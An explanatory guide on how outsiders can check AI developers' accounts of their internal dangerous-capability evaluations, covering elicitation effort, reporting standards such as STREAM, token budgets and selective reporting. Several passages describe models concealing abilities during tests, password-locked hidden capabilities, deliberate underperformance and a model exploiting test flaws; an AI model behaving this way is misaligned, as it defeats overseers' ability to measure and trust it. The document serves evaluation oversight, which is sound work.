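# How to check what AI developers say about their internal safety evaluations

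## What outsiders can and cannot learn about a safety test from the model alone

An internal safety evaluation is a test that an AI developer runs on its own model to find out whether the model could do serious harm. Many of these tests are dangerous capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-protected computer system. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run them before they release a model, and on some models that only their own staff use. They describe the results in a safety report, which they publish with the model and usually call a system card or model card.

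Some statements in a safety report describe the model, such as that it answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly or refuses most requests for help with explosives. Others, called process claims, describe how the developer conducted an evaluation, such as that its staff spent two weeks on a test, ran it 200 times, or used the same version of the model that customers later received. Anyone who can use the model can check many of the statements about it, at least roughly, by running the test again. But process claims concern events inside a company weeks or months earlier, and the model contains no record of them.

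### How a test result reaches a release decision

Developers write policies that set out how they will test their models and what they will do with the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls these policies frontier AI safety frameworks. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company runs a set of evaluations before it deploys a model, and decides beforehand what level of performance would indicate that the model may have reached a new tier of risk. Staff weigh the scores together with other evidence, such as the findings of experts who tried to misuse the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a related policy, an internal committee then recommends safeguards against harmful use, such as refusal training, filters and monitors. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. OpenAI holds back a model with "High" capabilities until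 safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and for "Critical" capabilities it also requires safeguards during development.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assigns the risk assessment to the company's own subject experts and the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. Both companies also take advice from outsiders, but at each, the people who run the tests, interpret the results and act on them mostly work for the same company.

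On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after a few days of internal evaluations, it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1 after further evaluations, placed the model at the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to reach it. Outsiders have relatively little reason to doubt a result like this, because it delayed the company and restricted its use of its own model. A result is harder to assess when the test finds nothing and the developer goes ahead.

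### Two test histories behind one model

A model's test results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out its best performance. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual methods: rewriting prompts, adjusting the model's settings, training it further on similar tasks, getting around its safeguards, and building software around it that supplies tools and lets it retry after mistakes. This software is called a harness, or scaffolding in the institute's paper. Doing too little of this work is called under-elicitation, and it leads a developer to measure less than the model can do.

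Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can write a working attack on a well-defended program. The developer states in its safety report that the model failed in all 200 attempts after two weeks of elicitation, and it releases the model.

In the careful version of this story, four engineers work on the test full time for the two weeks. They give the model a debugger and a file system and try several dozen prompts on practice programs, which they keep separate from the real test. They use a helpful-only model, trained to follow instructions but without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal would look the same as an inability in the final score. They read through the failed attempts, fix whatever looks fixable, run the final test 200 times and publish every result.

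In the careless version, one engineer has the same two weeks and spends eight of the ten working days getting the test software to run. The engineer tests an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through training, with a single prompt and no tools, and counts its refusals as failures. A colleague with a better harness runs 60 more attempts and sees three successes, but the team suspects a scoring fault and leaves that batch out. None of the other 200 attempts succeeds. The developer publishes the same sentence as in the careful version and could defend it as literally true.

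Both stories end with the same released model. To test a model is to send it inputs and read its outputs, and this leaves its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) as they were. Engineers who train a model further for the sake of elicitation can do so on a copy. Write $M$ for the released model, $H$ for the history of the developer's testing, and $R$ for whatever an outsider sees when testing the model in some particular way. Then

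$$P(R \mid M, H) = P(R \mid M).$$

An outsider examining a given model will observe the same things however the developer tested it, so no amount of access to the model can show whether the developer was careful.

Outsiders with access to a model can sometimes contradict a developer's claim about how it ran a test, if the claim is specific enough. Suppose the safety report gives the exact prompt, harness and settings and reports no successes in 200 attempts, but an outsider who repeats the test gets 20. At a success rate of 10%, the chance of getting none in 200 is less than one in a billion ($0.9^{200} \approx 7 \times 10^{-10}$), so something in the developer's description must be wrong for this model. If the outsider also gets no successes, that shows how such a test comes out, but not that the developer ran it.

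### What an outside success or failure shows

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A model that fails a task might succeed with a better prompt, more training or a better harness, and there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has reached the limit. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of flaws of one common type in CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. With a new harness later built by Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when it had several.

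Suppose an outsider gets the model in the invented example to write a working attack. This shows that any conclusion that the model lacked this ability was wrong, but not why it was wrong. The developer may have made little effort or left out successes. It may also have worked carefully and been unlucky. If its set-up gave the model a 1% chance on each attempt, all 200 attempts would fail about 13% of the time ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$). Or the outsider may have used a technique that nobody had thought of when the developer ran its test. How easily the outsider succeeded is some evidence about the developer's effort, though far from enough to establish what the developer did. If the outsider needed only an afternoon and standard tools, it is hard to believe that the developer did two weeks of serious work. If a specialist team needed six months, the developer could well have worked seriously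 for two weeks and still missed the ability.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported results that differed from Anthropic's own. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised Anthropic for not discussing the difference, because it could have come from weaker elicitation at Anthropic or merely from different choices of method and reporting. If the cause was mostly elicitation, the post argued, Anthropic's figures meant very little. Readers could not determine the cause from the two sets of results alone.

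An outsider who fails to draw out the ability learns much less than one who succeeds, even about the model. Outsiders often have less time, fewer tools and more restricted access than the developer had, and small differences of this kind matter. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of academic AI evaluations, cites METR's finding that, on certain tasks, changes in elicitation affected results far more than changes of model version. *FUSE* (2026), a set of dangerous capability tests on twelve models, also found that providers silently filtered what passed through their public interfaces, at rates from zero to 78.6%. Tests run through such an interface measure the filter and the model together, so a poor score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that it is being hidden by a filter the provider can later change.

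The model may also behave differently under test. Apollo Research (2026), another testing organisation, warns that a model that can deceive and can recognise an evaluation could appear harmless during it and act otherwise after release. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue more generally, in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, that a model hiding a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They accept that behavioural tests are good enough to show that a capability is present, but object to using them as proof that it is absent.

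If outsiders fail to get a model to show an ability, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it. It is even weaker evidence that the developer tested for it properly, because the failure is equally consistent with careful and careless testing by the developer.

### Four kinds of process claim

The careful and careless histories in the invented example differ in four ways, and the process claims in real safety reports are mostly about the same four.

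- Effort, meaning how many people worked on elicitation, for how long, and with what tools and computing budget. "Two weeks of elicitation" covers about 320 working hours in the careful history and about 16 in the careless one.
- Versions and prompts, meaning which checkpoint the developer tested, whether its safeguards were active, and what instructions and harness it had. An early checkpoint may lack abilities that later training adds.
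- Numbers of runs, meaning how many attempts the developer made and how it counted them. The LessWrong post complained that Anthropic had reported only four trials on one task, although performance varied a lot from trial to trial.
- Omissions, meaning results or whole tests that the developer left out. When these change the picture, the omission is selective reporting. The careless developer's missing batch had a success rate of 5%, against the published rate of zero.

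Published documents seldom settle these points. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with a reporting standard and found that all three companies' reports were weak in detailing elicitation conditions. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, who argue for independent audits, say that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman was harsher in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), writing that the companies do too little elicitation and share too little for outsiders to tell how bad the problem is.

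These details matter less if a test turns up a dangerous ability, because the result directly shows that the model has it. They matter a great deal when a release rests on a negative result, because finding nothing is only as informative as the search. OpenAI acknowledges this in its policy, which treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. It has also sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. But to decide whether it can rule something out, a developer has to judge how well it tested.

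Guidelines from METR (2024) suggest what should accompany a negative result. Evaluators should begin with basic elicitation, then judge whether a moderate amount of further work would probably fix each remaining failure. At the end they should write a report that addresses any warning signs and attests to the validity of the evaluation as a whole. A result of 200 failures means something quite different if most were crashes in the test software than if the model had working tools and misunderstood the problem, and readers cannot tell which happened from the count alone.

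### Whether repeated outside testing makes conduct unimportant

Some people will think that checking a developer's account of its tests is beside the point, because the public needs to know what the model can do, and a dozen independent teams with different methods will discover that better than any such check. Part of this argument comes from the AI Security Institute, which notes that outside testers lack the developer's conflict of interest and that repeated tests can keep up as new tools and elicitation methods appear. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart note that testers only need to find the capabilities that human attackers could draw out. Stein-Perlman, who has criticized the companies' reports, has also allowed that dangerous capability evaluations may not matter much.

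This argument seems largely right for a model that has been public for a year while skilled people attacked it, because the developer's original test is by then one attempt among many. It is much less convincing on the day of the release decision. The AI Security Institute says its standard tests take one to two weeks and its most thorough ones take several weeks. A developer may also be using a model internally before any outsider sees it.

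Good outside testing also depends on the developer providing much more than ordinary access to the model. The institute asks for a helpful-only model, the ability to switch off safeguards, and regular technical discussions in which the company shares its elicitation techniques and internal results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes arrangements for four outside organisations that include a secure on-site environment and discussions with employees.

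Repeated failures to find an ability are stronger evidence that it is absent when the attempts are independent. If ten teams each had an independent 30% chance of finding an ability that exists, all ten would miss it only about 3% of the time ($0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$). But if all ten use the same filtered interface, and the filter blocks the one approach that would succeed, they will all miss it. Outsiders usually cannot tell which situation they are in without information from the developer.

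Finally, outside results apply to the model outsiders tested. They are of little help in judging the developer's next negative result, on a model no outsider has tested yet. The main evidence then is whether the company's past accounts of its own testing were accurate.

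## Finding the process claims in a developer's safety report

The first step in checking a developer's account of its testing is to identify what the developer claimed. Safety reports seldom put these claims in one place. The model version may appear in a footnote, the number of attempts in a chart label, and the amount of elicitation in an introduction that covers a dozen tests. A practical approach is to mark every statement about what the developer did, note which statements are missing, and sort the claims by the kind of evidence that could confirm them.

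### Marking and sorting the claims

Suppose the developer in the invented example had written a little more in its safety report: "We tested a near-final version of the model with its safeguards removed. Over two weeks of elicitation with custom tools, it failed in all 200 attempts. Our experts concluded that further work would not have changed this."

Almost every phrase here contains a process claim. Even "failed in all 200 attempts" combines a fact about the model with a claim that the developer made 200 attempts. Technical labels can also contain process claims. A "best-of-five" score implies that the developer let the model answer each question five times and kept the best answer. Words like "near-final" and "custom" are also worth marking, because they sound informative but omit the important details.

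The evidence for such claims falls into four groups:

- Model access lets outsiders repeat a test, though not confirm that the developer ran it.
- Records include evaluation logs, saved checkpoints, test software and anything else that the developer dated and stored at the time.
- Testimony comes from people who did the work or watched it.
- Sometimes nothing is available, because nobody wrote anything down and nobody is likely to remember. How attentively an engineer read the failed attempts is a typical case.

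| Claim in the invented report | What it leaves open | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| "near-final version" | Which checkpoint, and how it differed from the released model | Records: the checkpoint's identifier in the logs |
| "safeguards removed" | Which safeguards, and whether the model still refused | Records: the model's settings and its answers |
| "two weeks of elicitation" | How many people worked on it, and for how many hours | Testimony, supported by dated changes to the test software |
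| "custom tools" | Which tools, with what limits on time and computing | Records: the harness itself |
| "failed in all 200 attempts" | How the developer counted crashes and refusals | Records for the attempts; model access for the general result |
| "further work would not have changed this" | Who made the judgement, and on what grounds | Testimony that experts made it; model access could later prove them wrong |
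| No statement about other attempts | Whether there were any | Records and testimony, or nothing if staff kept no record |

The developer holds nearly all the evidence in the right-hand column, so it helps to note beside each claim whether anyone outside the company has seen the evidence for it. If nobody has, the claim rests for now on the developer's word, which may be reliable.

A long report can contain a hundred claims like these, and most are not worth checking. The first claims to check are those behind a negative result that a release depended on. If the developer describes a test as minor evidence and would have made the same decision without it, the details of how staff ran it can wait.

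### STREAM as a list of what should be there

Missing statements are harder to spot than vague ones, so it helps to read with a checklist. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard that serves this purpose, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It applies to benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks, that measure chemical and biological capabilities. Its authors expect that it would be fairly easy to extend to other areas such as cybersecurity. STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories:

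- Threat relevance (3 criteria): what danger the test relates to, which scores would show that the ability is present or absent, and an example question with an answer.
- Test construction, grading and scoring (9): the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and how human or automated graders worked.
- Model elicitation (3): which version the developer tested, which safeguards were active, and which elicitation methods staff used.
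- Model performance (3): scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other test conditions.
- Baseline performance (5): how human experts did on the same test, or why the developer made no such comparison.
- Results interpretation (5): what the developer concluded, what results would have changed its mind, what it expects of the model in the near future, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

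Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

On each criterion, a report gets half a point for meeting the minimum level and a whole point if it also supplies all or most of the information listed for full credit. To meet the minimum for the model version, the developer must state which versions it tested, whether any was identical to the released model, and whether the safeguards were complete or reduced. If the developer tested only an earlier or altered version, full credit also requires an estimate of how that version's capabilities differed from the released model's.

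For elicitation methods, a developer must at least describe how staff prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, and whether it had tools or a harness. Full credit requires much more, including how staff developed the prompts, the limits on time or output length, the data used for any extra training, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary.

In the invented example, the developer originally wrote that the model failed in all 200 attempts after two weeks of elicitation. This sentence scores zero on all three elicitation criteria because it doesn't give the model version, safeguards or methods. It does give the number of attempts, but STREAM counts that only towards full credit on another criterion. The minimum for that criterion is a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, and the sentence scores zero because it doesn't include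 one.

STREAM also has a gap for process claims, because its elicitation criterion does not require any figure for staff time. McCaslin and colleagues' model answer for that criterion mentions six full-time researchers working for eight weeks, but they suggest reporting time spent only as a way to describe attempts to get around safeguards. A developer could therefore earn full credit for its elicitation methods without revealing how many hours of work its "two weeks" contained, so readers need to ask about staff time themselves.

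The more important limit is that STREAM grades the reporting and not the test. The careless developer in the invented example could have scored very well if it had openly described its early checkpoint, single prompt, lack of tools and discarded batch. McCaslin and colleagues accept this because such a report would give readers enough information to see that the test was poor. They also warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Because graders work from the report alone, a false statement earns the same points as a true one. A high score means that a developer has made claims specific enough to check, but a careful developer that writes short reports could score low.

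Graders count only what appears in the safety report, so that readers have all the evidence in one document. Someone checking a particular claim has no reason to follow this rule and will often find missing details in the paper that introduced a benchmark or in the developer's earlier reports.

### Audit Cards, Evaluation Cards and the runs nobody mentions

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers the people and resources behind a test in more detail. Its checklist includes who the evaluators were, how many took part and for how long, what access and computing power they had, who paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. This fills STREAM's gap on staff time. Reports are also weakest on the people and resources behind a test. The paper scores 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside organisations, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive).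 The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which includes conflicts of interest.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents software that gathers published results from many sources and flags what is missing. By mid-2026 it covered 5,816 models and more than 100,000 results. It shows whether a result comes with the settings needed to repeat it, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider reported the result, and whether different reports of the same test disagree.

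None of this directly addresses runs that a developer made but did not report. STREAM comes fairly close, because it requires a developer either to give results for major variations in the test conditions or to state that it did not test any. Staufer and colleagues ask what the evaluators excluded from the scope, what they will redact, and whether they had the resources for everything they planned. But a developer could truthfully provide all of this information and still leave out a batch of attempts made under the same conditions as the ones it reported.

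Evaluation Cards draws on published results, so it doesn't include unpublished runs. It has a field for a preregistration, a plan that the evaluator files before the test, which could help a reader notice that a promised result never appeared. Ghosh and colleagues found that field empty throughout their collection. For now, the reader has to ask separately whether the developer reported every run of the test on that model and, if not, how it chose which to report.

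### How three safety reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti, who co-wrote STREAM, applied it to three safety reports from spring 2025. These were OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report independently and wrote down their reasons, then all three met to settle disagreements. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them.

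| Safety report | Test | Criteria met at least in part | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 | 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench subset (biology research), its highest score | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its two highest-scoring tests | 5 each | 19 |

Together, the three companies did better than any of them did alone. Judged by the best reporting from any of the three on each criterion, they met 16 of 23 criteria at least in part, including eight in full. For example, Google DeepMind published confidence intervals for a virology test but no scores from human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. A developer would struggle to argue that a detail is too sensitive to publish when a competitor has already published it for the same test.

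Readers can sometimes supply a comparison that a report leaves out, and this can change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. The graders added human scores from other publications and found that the model beat experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

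The three reports all fell short of even the minimum on seven criteria. The graders single out three of these:

- No report gave an example question from any of the tests. Anthropic, for instance, described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge without making clear whether they called for recalling facts or planning a process.
- No report gave full details of its elicitation.
- No report set out concretely what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but not how results would combine to indicate a higher level of risk.

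The graders acknowledge that their grades involve some judgement, and they helped write the standard they applied. The companies could not have followed that standard because it did not yet exist. However, the graders chose relatively detailed reports and passed over companies that had published little or nothing, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse.

Reporting may well have improved since then, and the graders had the impression that it was becoming more detailed. The 2026 figures from Ghosh and colleagues are less encouraging. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark where both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied none. Most of this collection concerns ordinary benchmarks, and a blank may only mean that the software missed a detail published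 elsewhere. Still, settings such as temperature take one line to report and reveal very little, so secrecy is unlikely to be the main reason for omitting them.

### When developers have reasons to withhold details

There can be reasons to withhold some details. A full account of how staff got a model to help with a biological weapon could serve as instructions for someone who wanted to build one. Even a general account may draw attention to a danger that few people had considered. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well without having the ability being tested. This problem is called contamination. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian government's industry department, treats openness as the default but recommends keeping a large proportion of test questions private for this reason. Developers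 may also regard their elicitation methods and custom-built tests as trade secrets.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* reflects the early thinking of the forum's member companies on which details to publish and which to restrict. In general, it recommends publishing the models tested, the broad methods, the main findings, the study's limitations and example tasks. In-depth methods and detailed interpretation should go to a trusted network of government agencies, researchers and other developers. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets should stay with the developer and the few others who need them.

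Elicitation techniques fall in the middle tier, so under these guidelines the public would not see much of what it needs to judge a negative result. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many experts wanted these techniques made public, but there was too little agreement to recommend it. The forum does suggest that developers could publish the number of hours spent on elicitation and general principles such as the use of tools.

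Some experts the forum consulted would have developers disclose more detail when they claim that a model lacks an ability. Readers need that detail to assess the claim, and it should be less useful to an attacker if the model really cannot do the dangerous thing. This seems mostly right, although a technique that failed on one model might work on a stronger one a few months later.

Developers leave out much more than the reasons for secrecy justify. The risk of misuse justifies withholding a prompt that got past the safeguards, and contamination justifies withholding most of the questions. Neither is much of a reason to withhold the date of a checkpoint, the number of runs, the number of refusals or the hours that staff worked. Trade secrecy could justify withholding more, since computing budgets and test software may interest competitors, but outsiders can't easily judge whether a given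 detail is commercially valuable. Secrecy doesn't explain the missing example questions either. All three companies in the 2025 comparison belong to the forum, which recommends publishing one question per benchmark with any hazardous parts blacked out.

For details that really are sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues propose an attestation, in which the developer gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and includes a statement from that party in its safety report. If the missing detail concerns elicitation, the third party vouches for how rigorous the elicitation was. Graders then treat the detail as reported. Developers may also have a legal duty to report some withheld details to regulators.

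An attestation adds a third party's testimony to a claim that previously rested on the developer's word alone. How much it adds depends on what the third party saw and what it is willing to say. In one of the STREAM paper's model answers, an imaginary developer reports that six government experts reviewed its methods and confirmed its risk rating. Until the experts say so themselves, this is still only the developer's claim. A reviewer who has read a description of the elicitation plan can say that the plan was sensible, but would need to have seen the logs or watched the work to say that staff carried it out.

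## Judging how hard the developer tried to draw out dangerous capabilities

A developer can put effort into elicitation in five main ways: improving the prompts, building a better harness and tools, allowing more tokens and attempts per task, training the model further, and giving staff enough time to do all this well. Neglecting any one of them can lower a score. For example, a large token budget helps little if the harness loses track of the task early on, and even an excellent harness can't help if the model misreads its instructions.

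The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published much of the evidence on the effects of elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research which found that elicitation can improve a model's performance about as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing power.

### Prompts

A model may fail a task because the instructions were ambiguous, the scoring software expected a different format, or the wording triggered a refusal. Such failures reveal little about the model's abilities, and staff who read the failed attempts can often fix these problems in an afternoon.

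In *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, nine countries and the European Union recommend that evaluators record every change they make to a prompt, why they made it, and how it affected the results. They also recommend recording the settings that evaluators tried and discarded. The network wrote this advice for outside evaluators running fairly simple automated tests, but a developer could keep the same records for any test.

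The network also recommends dividing the test tasks into separate sets. Evaluators explore with a handful of tasks, tune their prompts on perhaps 70–80% of the total, and use the rest only for the final score. Otherwise they may fit the prompts to the quirks of particular tasks and inflate the score. This matters less for a negative result, because an inflated score that still falls below a danger threshold is, if anything, reassuring. The greater risk with a negative result is that staff wrote the prompts for an older model and never adapted them.

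A developer should therefore state how many prompts staff tried, whether they tuned those prompts for this model, and how much better the final prompt did than the first. The careless developer in the invented example would have to report that its staff tried only one prompt.

### Tools and harness

The harness matters most on long tasks, where the model has to use tools, remember what it has tried and recover from mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo's improvement with Project Naptime's harness was one example. More recently, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, when the harness used compaction. Compaction preserves the important information from earlier in a task, often as a summary, so that the model can keep working after it would otherwise have run out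 of room. OpenAI shows the improvement in a chart without giving a figure in the text, but concludes that testing certain models without compaction would understate their abilities.

For each test, the developer should list the tools, describe how the harness handles long tasks and errors, and explain why it chose that harness. OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, because users are likely to rely on it. The same minimum seems reasonable for a developer's internal tests. If customers can buy a better harness than the one the safety team used, the result is weak evidence of what they could do with the model.

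A simple, standard harness can be the right choice for comparing models, since it makes differences in their scores easier to interpret. But a developer that chose its harness for this purpose shouldn't present the score as the most the model can do.

### Tokens and attempts

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a model may use on a task, or limit its turns, time or cost. If the limit is too low, the model may fail simply because the test stopped.

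AISI has measured this effect on its own cyber ranges. According to OpenAI, raising the budget there from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI does not state whether the 59% is a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. A model that completed 20% of the steps at the lower budget would complete about 32% at the higher one if the increase is relative, and 79% if it is in percentage points. The 59% is also the largest gain, not the typical one. The figure is good evidence that budgets matter, but readers shouldn't use it to adjust another developer's score.

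Other results from AISI are easier to interpret. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In tests on shorter cyber tasks, AISI and the security company Irregular found that about 8% were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. A developer can easily afford one such run, but the cost adds up over many tasks and repeats.

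The effect varies a lot between tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual on five public benchmarks. They used one simple harness with compaction and let the models submit answers repeatedly. Each model made ten attempts at each task, and in five of those attempts the researchers told it whether its answers were right.

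| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
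| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, over 600 times more tokens made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Some question-and-answer tests of biological knowledge may therefore respond to extra tokens more like HealthBench than like a cyber range, but McFadyen and colleagues didn't test any bioweapons benchmarks.

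The number of attempts also matters, as does the feedback the model gets between them. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. A hacker gets this feedback from the attack itself, which either works or fails, but someone following a biological protocol may not find out for weeks whether it worked.

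McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. With the shorter attempts, the chance of at least one success rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with the shorter attempts. So a total token budget is hard to interpret unless the developer also states the limit per attempt, the number of attempts and submissions, what feedback the model received, and whether one success was enough to pass.

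Developers often keep the same token budget from one model to the next to compare scores. A fixed budget gets riskier over time because newer models make better use of large budgets. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best recent models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI still uses the 2.5 million token limit to compare models and acknowledges that it understates what they can do.

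### Further training

Training a copy of the model on similar tasks can bring out abilities that prompts miss. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions. On a code-writing task, only further training recovered the ability from models that the researchers had made especially resistant. The researchers hid these abilities on purpose, so the experiment shows that prompting can miss an ability but not how often it does so in ordinary models.

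The developer should state whether staff trained the model further, on what data and for how long, and give the scores before and after. Using a helpful-only model doesn't replace further training, since a model that never refuses may still perform worse on the task than it would after that training.

When a developer skips further training, how much that matters depends on who could do it later. Anyone can train a model whose weights are public, and some developers sell further training as a service. If customers can reach a model only through a filtered interface, the main concern is that someone might steal the weights and train it further.

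### Staff time

Staff time raises a score only by improving the other four components, mostly when people read failed attempts and work out what went wrong. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, which suggests that experience matters as well as hours. The developer should state how many people worked on the test, for how many hours, and what experience they had.

Even an accurate number of hours is weak evidence, because the careless developer's engineer spent most of the two weeks getting the software to run. Also reporting how the score changed during the work would be much more informative. If the score rose to 8% in the first week and stayed there through another 150 hours of serious attempts, the team had probably found most of what it was going to find. If it was still rising when the work ended, the team stopped too early.

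Hours of human work are also becoming a poorer measure of effort as AI does more of the work. For example, AISI's testers used Codex to build a custom harness for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards. Developers that use AI agents for elicitation should report that work too.

### What OpenAI recommends and what developers disclose

In May 2026, OpenAI set out what outside evaluators should report. It began by distinguishing three claims that an evaluation can support: that a model has a certain level of capability, that its safeguards withstand a certain kind of attack, or that one model does better than another under the same conditions. Evaluators should say which claim they are making and then report, as far as security and confidentiality allow:

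- what the tasks test;
- the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards;
- the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money, with the expected cost of each success where this applies;
- the elicitation methods, and how closely the test matches the broader claim;
- how they checked for problems that could distort the score, such as refusals, broken tasks, cheating, or a model that deliberately underperforms.

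Such problems can distort scores in either direction. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take people about 13 hours, but reduced the estimate to about 6 hours after excluding successes the model got by exploiting flaws in the tests.

These are good recommendations, although the list has no figure for staff time. When performance is still improving at the highest feasible budget, OpenAI wants evaluators to say clearly that the result is only a lower bound. OpenAI wrote these recommendations for outsiders, but the same reasoning applies to a developer's own tests.

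OpenAI's own reports have followed the recommendations only in part. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the 2025 report on GPT-5 mentioned custom training, harnesses and prompts but did not specify which tests used them. The report on GPT-5.5, which came out shortly before the recommendations, was more specific. According to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it described the tools that the model had in hacking tests and stated the number of attempts. In one set of hacking challenges, the model had 16 attempts per task, and a success in any 12 counted as a pass. The institute's summary gives token limits only for tests that AISI ran, though it may omit details from the report.

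OpenAI has disclosed less about ordinary benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues found that its announcements of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 did not state any limits on tokens, turns, time or cost for either of the two software benchmarks. Such omissions are common across the industry. Of the 61 papers, company publications and leaderboards they checked, 69% gave no token budget and 56% did not say how many independent attempts the model made at each task.

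All of these OpenAI documents predate the recommendations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) is a fairer test because it was published after the recommendations. It concludes that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. To assess that conclusion by OpenAI's own standard, a reader would look for the budget for each relevant test and a statement of whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out.

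The Future of Life Institute also compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation for their 2025 models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each gave some details:

- Anthropic reported flexible token limits in cyber tests, five attempts per question in a virology test, and prompts that staff revised after studying failures.
- Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests, and either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours in tests of AI research skills.
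- OpenAI reported tools and 12 attempts in hacking challenges, besides the methods that it did not match to particular tests.

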